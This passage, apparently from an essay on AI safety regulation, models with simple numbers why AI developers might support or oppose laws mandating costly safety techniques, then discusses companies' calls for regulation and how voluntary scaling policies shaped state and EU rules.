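A developer that wants to use a technique but fears being undercut has a reason to want a law requiring it. In the earlier example, two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a developer that wins without the technique runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the tax is high and both skip the technique, each gets 47.5 on average, compared with 50 if a law makes both use it. A developer that had adopted it alone would gain much more from the law, going from 10 to 50.

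Opposition to the law would come from a developer that skips the technique while its rival uses it. If skipping lets it win nine times out of ten, it gets 85.5 and would lose 35.5 under the law. If the tax is low enough that it wins only 55 times in 100, it gets 52.25 and would lose just 2.25. A technique with a low tax therefore meets far less resistance, but its supporters are also less eager, because the lone adopter's gain from the law falls from 40 to 5.

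Leading companies have asked for regulation. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In June, Anthropic called for binding safety rules with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, and wanted state laws to remain in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026). Fines tied to worldwide revenue could be large enough to make skipping a $3 billion precaution unprofitable, unlike fines of $1 million.

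But a company may support a federal law mainly because it would replace stricter or less predictable state laws, so the provisions it asks for are better evidence of its motives than its support for a law. A company that wants its rivals to adopt a costly technique should support a regulator that can set standards and raise them, and Anthropic's October draft gave no regulator that power. Williams and Freund had made a related criticism in the spring in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that if Anthropic believes competition prevents it from taking stronger measures alone, it should, by its own logic, push harder for strong rules.

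Williams and Freund also describe how a voluntary practice became law. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, and these became a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could copy a practice that companies had already shown they could afford. A cheap known solution could become law the same way. But California's law came two years after Anthropic's framework, and it required companies to have a framework without setting how safe their models must be.
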